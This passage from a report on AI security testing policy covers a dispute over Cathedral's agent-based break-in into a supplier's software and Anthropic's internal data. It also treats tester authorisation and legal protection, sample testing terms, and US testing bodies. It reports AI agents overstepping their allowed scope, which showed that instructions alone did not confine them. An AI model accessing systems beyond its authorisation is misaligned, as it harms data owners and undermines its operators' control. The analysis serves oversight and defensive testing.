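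The 12-hour figure may also understate the effort. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the total effort was days, and the failed attempts are some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. A test report that starts counting when the testers switch to an easier target omits both the earlier effort and that evidence.

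Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. AISI's test could not measure this kind of response. But the agents had reached internal data before losing access, and the monitoring apparently missed the rest of the activity.

### Scope, permission and legal protection

Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not fully following the rules for outside testers and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Limiting access to data is separate from following the rules, because a tester can open very few files and still enter a system that the rules exclude.

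A tester needs authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it. The scope is the set of systems, methods and dates that the permission covers. In an ordinary penetration test, the tester and the client negotiate the scope beforehand. Cathedral instead relied on a standing offer, which Chowdhary calls a vulnerability disclosure programme and 凤凰网 calls a bug bounty programme. In both, a company publishes rules and invites anyone to report flaws. A bounty programme also pays for them. Such offers attract many more testers than a company could hire, but the testers may interpret the rules without speaking to the company.

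Software from suppliers makes outside testing harder. Anthropic can let outsiders test its own systems, but it can't give permission on behalf of a supplier whose servers also hold other customers' data. A criminal would ignore this limit, so a test that respects it may miss the easiest way in. Anthropic can solve this by getting its main suppliers' consent in advance, perhaps as a condition of buying the software.

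The law gives testers only partial protection. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue for some losses. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, other countries or a company that wants to sue. Many companies therefore promise not to take legal action against testers who follow their rules. This helps, but a tester accused of breaking those rules may also be accused of breaking the law.

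Clear terms would prevent some of these disputes. The table shows terms that the fictional Lyon developer and an outside team using AI agents might agree on.

| Subject | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Systems | The public website and the staff login page. Anything else needs written permission |
| Suppliers | Only software whose supplier has consented in writing |
| Control of the agents | The testers' software blocks every address that is not on the list, and one person can stop all the agents at once |
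| Data | The agents may open one record to prove that they have access, and copy nothing |
| Activity log | The developer receives a complete log of the agents' actions, including failed attempts |
| Reporting | Serious findings within 24 hours. The testers may publish after 90 days |
| Legal promise | The developer will not sue over good-faith testing, or over an accidental breach that the testers report at once |

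The terms about agents matter because an agent can try thousands of actions while its operators sleep. The break-ins of 2026 showed that telling a model which systems it may access is not enough, so the limits have to be built into the software around it. With a complete log, people could also settle most disputes like the one over what Cathedral disclosed.

AISI avoided these problems by attacking a network it had built itself. GAO's covert testers used the companies' products and did not break into anyone's computers, but at least some of their requests led to sanctions such as suspended accounts. A private researcher who did the same would risk losing access to the product and might face a legal claim for breaking its terms of use. The ban on retaliation in the EU's Code of Practice would offer little protection, because a covert tester can hardly follow the developer's disclosure rules.

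### The US testing centre

AISI's US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took part in Gray Swan's follow-up competition. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let CAISI test models before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). On paper, this is the same kind of access that AISI had to GPT-6.2 Astra.

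The centre has since become less visible. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, describes a centre with a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

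Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers who take part give the US government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the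 assessments. The government also completed a voluntary testing framework in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

It is reasonable to keep the test questions and any working attack secret, but harder to justify withholding the number of runs, the conditions and the overall result. AISI published all three for Zero Energy, and the NCSC could then advise other organisations on how to respond.

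The American results have no clear route to a regulator. The centre can't block a model, and no federal agency licenses models the way the FDA clears medical devices. AISI isn't a regulator either, but it publishes findings. A developer could pass on an American finding, for example in its Model Report to the EU's AI Office. But national security law may require the developer to leave it out, so a classified finding that a model is dangerous might never reach the one authority that can order the model's withdrawal from the European market.
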